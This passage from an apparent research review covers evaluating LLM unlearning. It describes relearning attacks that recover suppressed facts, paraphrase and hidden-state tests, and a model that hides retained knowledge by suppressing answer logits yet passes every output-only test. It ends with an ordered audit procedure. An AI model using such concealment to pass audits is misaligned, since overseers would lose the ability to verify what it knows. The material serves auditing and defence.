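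That percentage somewhat overstates the attack's success because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 70.4%. The attack would then have recovered 45.4 of the 55 percentage points above guessing, or about 83%. The reported result is also the best over several learning rates and up to six epochs. Neither point changes the conclusion that these methods had mostly hidden the facts.

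A control with invented birthdays supports this. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so training on some birthdays taught it little about the others.

They also tested whether the attack works when a model is trained to suppress some facts and keep very similar ones. They first taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. After training on part of the suppressed set, accuracy on the rest of that set returned to 83%. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some would not uncover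 the others, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Comparing with a retain-only model

When the facts are not independent, a retain-only model given the same further training as the unlearned model can provide the missing baseline. Suppose the unlearned model goes from 5% to 60% on the held-out facts and the retain-only model goes from 5% to 25%. The training may explain the rise to 25%, and the remaining 35 percentage points suggest that knowledge survived unlearning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes a similar standard from work on vision models, which requires the unlearned model to do no better than the retrained one after both have had the same training.

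This comparison is especially important when the new training includes the removed answers. *BLADE* (2026) reports that both its own unlearning method and a competing one became less effective after one epoch of training on the forget set. Since that set contains the answers, some of the recovery may be new learning.

The increase in accuracy can also mislead. Suppose relearning raises one unlearned model's accuracy from 30% to 60% and another's from 50% to 65%. The second model improves less but gets more of the removed facts right. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends comparing accuracy on held-out facts after relearning, or comparing models that start from the same accuracy.

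Further training may repair a damaged model as well as uncover hidden facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr model that gradient ascent had damaged so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%. Relearning raised its accuracy on the removed knowledge by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose to 55%. Much of the 17-point gain probably came from the model regaining its ability to answer questions at all. On three models, including Zephyr, the methods whose output looked best before the attack had the most removed knowledge return after it, which is another reason not to rely on output alone.

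### Why unrelated training can restore a fact

A removed fact can come back after further training, even when the new data contains none of the removed facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* calls this benign relearning and attributes it mainly to syntax, meaning that training on sentences structured like the forgotten ones brings them back. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more general explanation, in which an update that makes one text more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Training on a related text may therefore raise the probability of the removed knowledge more than that of its alternatives. This theory covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning.

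*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in networks small enough that every weight can be inspected. Each network has two layers and has to recognise whether an input satisfies any of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Some neurons in the first layer have large weights on the variables of one or more clauses, so a clause can be seen in the weights. The researchers treated each clause as a concept and removed one, while making sure the network still recognised the others. They then trained the network for up to 60 epochs and counted the concept as recovered if the network recognised it at least 80% of the time.

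The table shows how often training on only the other clauses was enough, when no two clauses shared a variable. The last column is the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after removal, averaged over the neurons that detect clauses. It is 0 if the weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Removal method | Concept recovered | Median epochs, where recovered | Change in weights |
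|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 | 0.000 |
| Subtracting a task vector | 83% | 14 | 0.004 |
| Distillation | 0% | | 1.013 |

A task vector is the change in weights that strengthens a concept, so subtracting it should weaken the concept. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors hardly changed the pattern of the clause's weights, while distillation produced an entirely different one. When clauses shared variables, recovery was more common for gradient ascent (83%) and task vectors (100%), but stayed rare for distillation (6%).

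To find out how the concept returns, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight change produced by further training on other clauses with the change that would undo the removal. For a clause with four variables, a random change would have, on average, about 42% of its length in the direction that undoes the removal. With task vectors, the measured share was about 99%. They conclude that further training tends to reverse the removal.

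Symmetry may explain part of that figure. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so removal may lower their weights by similar amounts. Any later training that raises them by similar amounts would then move them back along the same line, even if it had no specific tendency to reverse the removal. Either way, the pattern that distinguished the clause was still in the weights, and a general change was enough to make it effective again. The comparison with distillation supports this explanation, although nobody has shown that it applies to facts in language models.

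### Predicting recovery with J-Access

Relearning requires a new training run for every model and setting, so a test that could predict the result from hidden states would save a lot of work. For this purpose, Song and colleagues proposed J-Access, a score for how often the Jacobian lens finds the name of a forgotten author whom the model doesn't name.

The lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is averaged over a thousand prompts, so it reflects what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to say, at that position or later, rather than how one prompt happens to use that state. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's top tokens are mostly uninterpretable, so it may miss a fact in the early layers, where recall seems to begin. The basic version can also return only single tokens, which makes it awkward to use for names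 made of several tokens.

The lens assigns each token a direction at each layer, so experimenters can also use it to intervene. For example, they can swap a hidden state's coordinates along the directions for "Paris" and "Rome" and leave everything at right angles to both unchanged. This patches a two-dimensional subspace without needing labelled pairs.

Most of the 398 unlearned models scored above the retain-only level. To test whether the score predicts recovery, Song and colleagues trained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. An answer counted as revived if its overlap with the right answer rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half. They then took the share of answers revived in each unlearned model and subtracted the share that the same training revived in the retain-only model.

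Models with higher J-Access scores had more revived answers, but the rank correlation was only 0.35. Within individual unlearning methods it was 0.45, and it rose to 0.71 when the lens covered words from the answers as well as the author's name. The score had a stronger correlation, −0.70, with the number of training steps needed for recovery. But its correlation with revived answers was just 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which are the models for which an auditor would most need a prediction.

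J-Access could not predict which answers would return. A revived answer had a higher score than one that stayed hidden 50.4% of the time, where 50% is chance. A version based on the words of the answer reached 55.5%, and the probability the model assigned to the answer before the attack reached 58.2%. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a shared route to many facts, so relearning a few facts reopens it for the others. Which ones return would then depend mostly on the course of the new training. An auditor who cares about one fact therefore can't use a model's J-Access score in place of a relearning test.

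In the few cases that Song and colleagues compared, models with higher Unlearning Depth Scores recovered fewer answers after the relearning attack. In GradDiff models, 2.5% of answers came back at a score of 0.97, compared with 80% at 0.34. For RMU, the shares were 0% at 0.99 and 69.5% at 0.17. But a measure that predicts recovery may still be a poor training target. When Song and colleagues trained models to minimise J-Access, the training hid the knowledge instead of deleting it.

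### New wordings of the same question

An unlearned model may suppress a fact only when prompted with the wordings used to remove it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught nine small models from five families invented facts, some to be removed later and others to be kept. For each of 45 combinations of model and random seed, they trained a reference model on the same data without the facts to be removed. They then used several methods to remove those facts, producing 820 unlearned models.

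Some of these models matched the reference well on the wordings used in training. But on new paraphrases, their loss on the removed facts was on average 2.82 lower than if they had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high ($e^{2.82} \approx 17$). Methods that trained directly on the facts' wording, such as gradient ascent and NPO, were especially prone to this, with 77% to 87% of their models showing significant knowledge of the removed facts in new wordings. Methods that edited the weights more directly generalised better but did more damage to the facts that were meant to stay.

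Yang and Yeung detect leftover knowledge without using the reference model. For each removed fact, they subtract the base model's loss on new paraphrases from the unlearned model's loss. The base model had not learned any of the invented facts. They do the same for other invented facts that neither model learned. Suppose the base model has a loss of 9 on both kinds of fact, and the unlearned model has a loss of 6 on a removed fact and 8.8 on a never-learned one. The changes are −3 and −0.2, and the much larger drop for the removed fact suggests that the unlearned model still retains some of it. A rank test then checks whether the changes are significantly lower for the removed facts as a group than for the never-learned ones. In all 45 cases, the test detected leftover knowledge in a model from which nothing had been removed, and in 44 it detected none in the reference model.

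The test works for a single fact if there are enough never-learned facts for comparison. With $n$ of them, the removed fact has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of ranking lowest by luck. Reaching the usual 5% significance level therefore requires at least 19, even if the removed fact has by far the lowest value.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing. Of the 322 models that passed, only 28% were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent. Yang and Yeung also tested a model that kept all its knowledge but subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers it was supposed to have lost. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test that used only its output, including the tests for equivalence and for facts that should be kept. They note that detecting such a model requires a relearning test or access to its internals.

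### Auditing without a retain-only model

The main practical limit is that real pretrained models have no retain-only twin. Even in a small experiment, one twin is not an exact standard, because the loss on individual facts varies between training runs. When Yang and Yeung retrained their reference models, the 90th percentile of this variation had a median of 0.93 across model families and reached 2.92 in the least stable family. A smaller difference between an unlearned model and its twin is therefore weak evidence about any single fact.

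An experimenter without a twin can run only the second stage of the Unlearning Depth Score and average the losses. Across the 150 models, this average gave almost the same ranking as the full score (rank correlation 0.994), so it is good enough for choosing between unlearning methods. It doesn't show how much of a fact is left, because that depends on the missing baseline. A loss of 1.2 would mean complete erasure if the baseline were 1.2, but only 30% erasure if it were 4.

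Using invented facts avoids the problem, but the results may not apply to facts learned in pretraining. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, the recovery rate for birthdays taught by fine-tuning was below 35% with two of the three unlearning methods, which is not far above guessing, but it was high with the third, RMU. Tests on fine-tuned facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is, though Deeb and Roger used only one dataset of such facts.

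Comparing a removed fact with facts the model never learned is a poor test when the removed fact is easy to infer. On TOFU, Yang and Yeung found that a model trained only on the retained data had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten authors, but about 8 on comparable new questions. Their test rejected every unlearned model and would probably have rejected a perfectly unlearned one too. The Eiffel Tower's location has the same problem, because a model that knows Eiffel was a French engineer may guess "Paris". For pretrained models, the best available option is to use independent facts, such as exact years, because the baseline is then chance.

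### An order of tests for one fact

Suppose a developer claims to have removed the locations of several landmarks, including the Eiffel Tower, and an auditor has both the original and the unlearned model. The auditor should start with the tests that take the least effort and stop only if one gives clear evidence that the fact remains.

1. Ask for the location in wordings that the developer did not use. Measure the probability of "Paris" as well as the model's chosen answer, and confirm that the original model answers correctly. For comparison, invent at least 19 landmarks with French-sounding names and measure how likely the unlearned model is to place them in Paris. If it favours "Paris" much more strongly for the Eiffel Tower, it probably still has the fact.

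2. Read the hidden states with the Jacobian lens and with a generative decoder trained on other landmarks, after checking that both find "Paris" in the original model. The invented landmarks are again a useful control, because a reader may favour "Paris" after any French name.

3. Patch the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model, one layer at a time. In place of the retain-only model's states, use the original model's states for an invented landmark whose name has the same number of tokens. This is only a rough baseline, since it changes the landmark's identity too. If the unlearned model's states cause a much smaller loss, the original model can still use them to reach "Paris", though it may be supplying part of the answer itself. Repeat the test with a subspace for landmarks' cities, learned without the Eiffel Tower.

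4. Train copies of the unlearned model on the other removed landmarks, leaving out the Eiffel Tower and everything else in Paris. Use several learning rates and random seeds, because a single fact may return in one run and stay hidden in another. Then measure the probability of "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower and for the invented landmarks, and check the model's general accuracy before and after. If "Paris" becomes much more likely only for the Eiffel Tower, the new training has probably uncovered the fact. If it rises equally for the invented names, the model has probably just become readier to guess "Paris".
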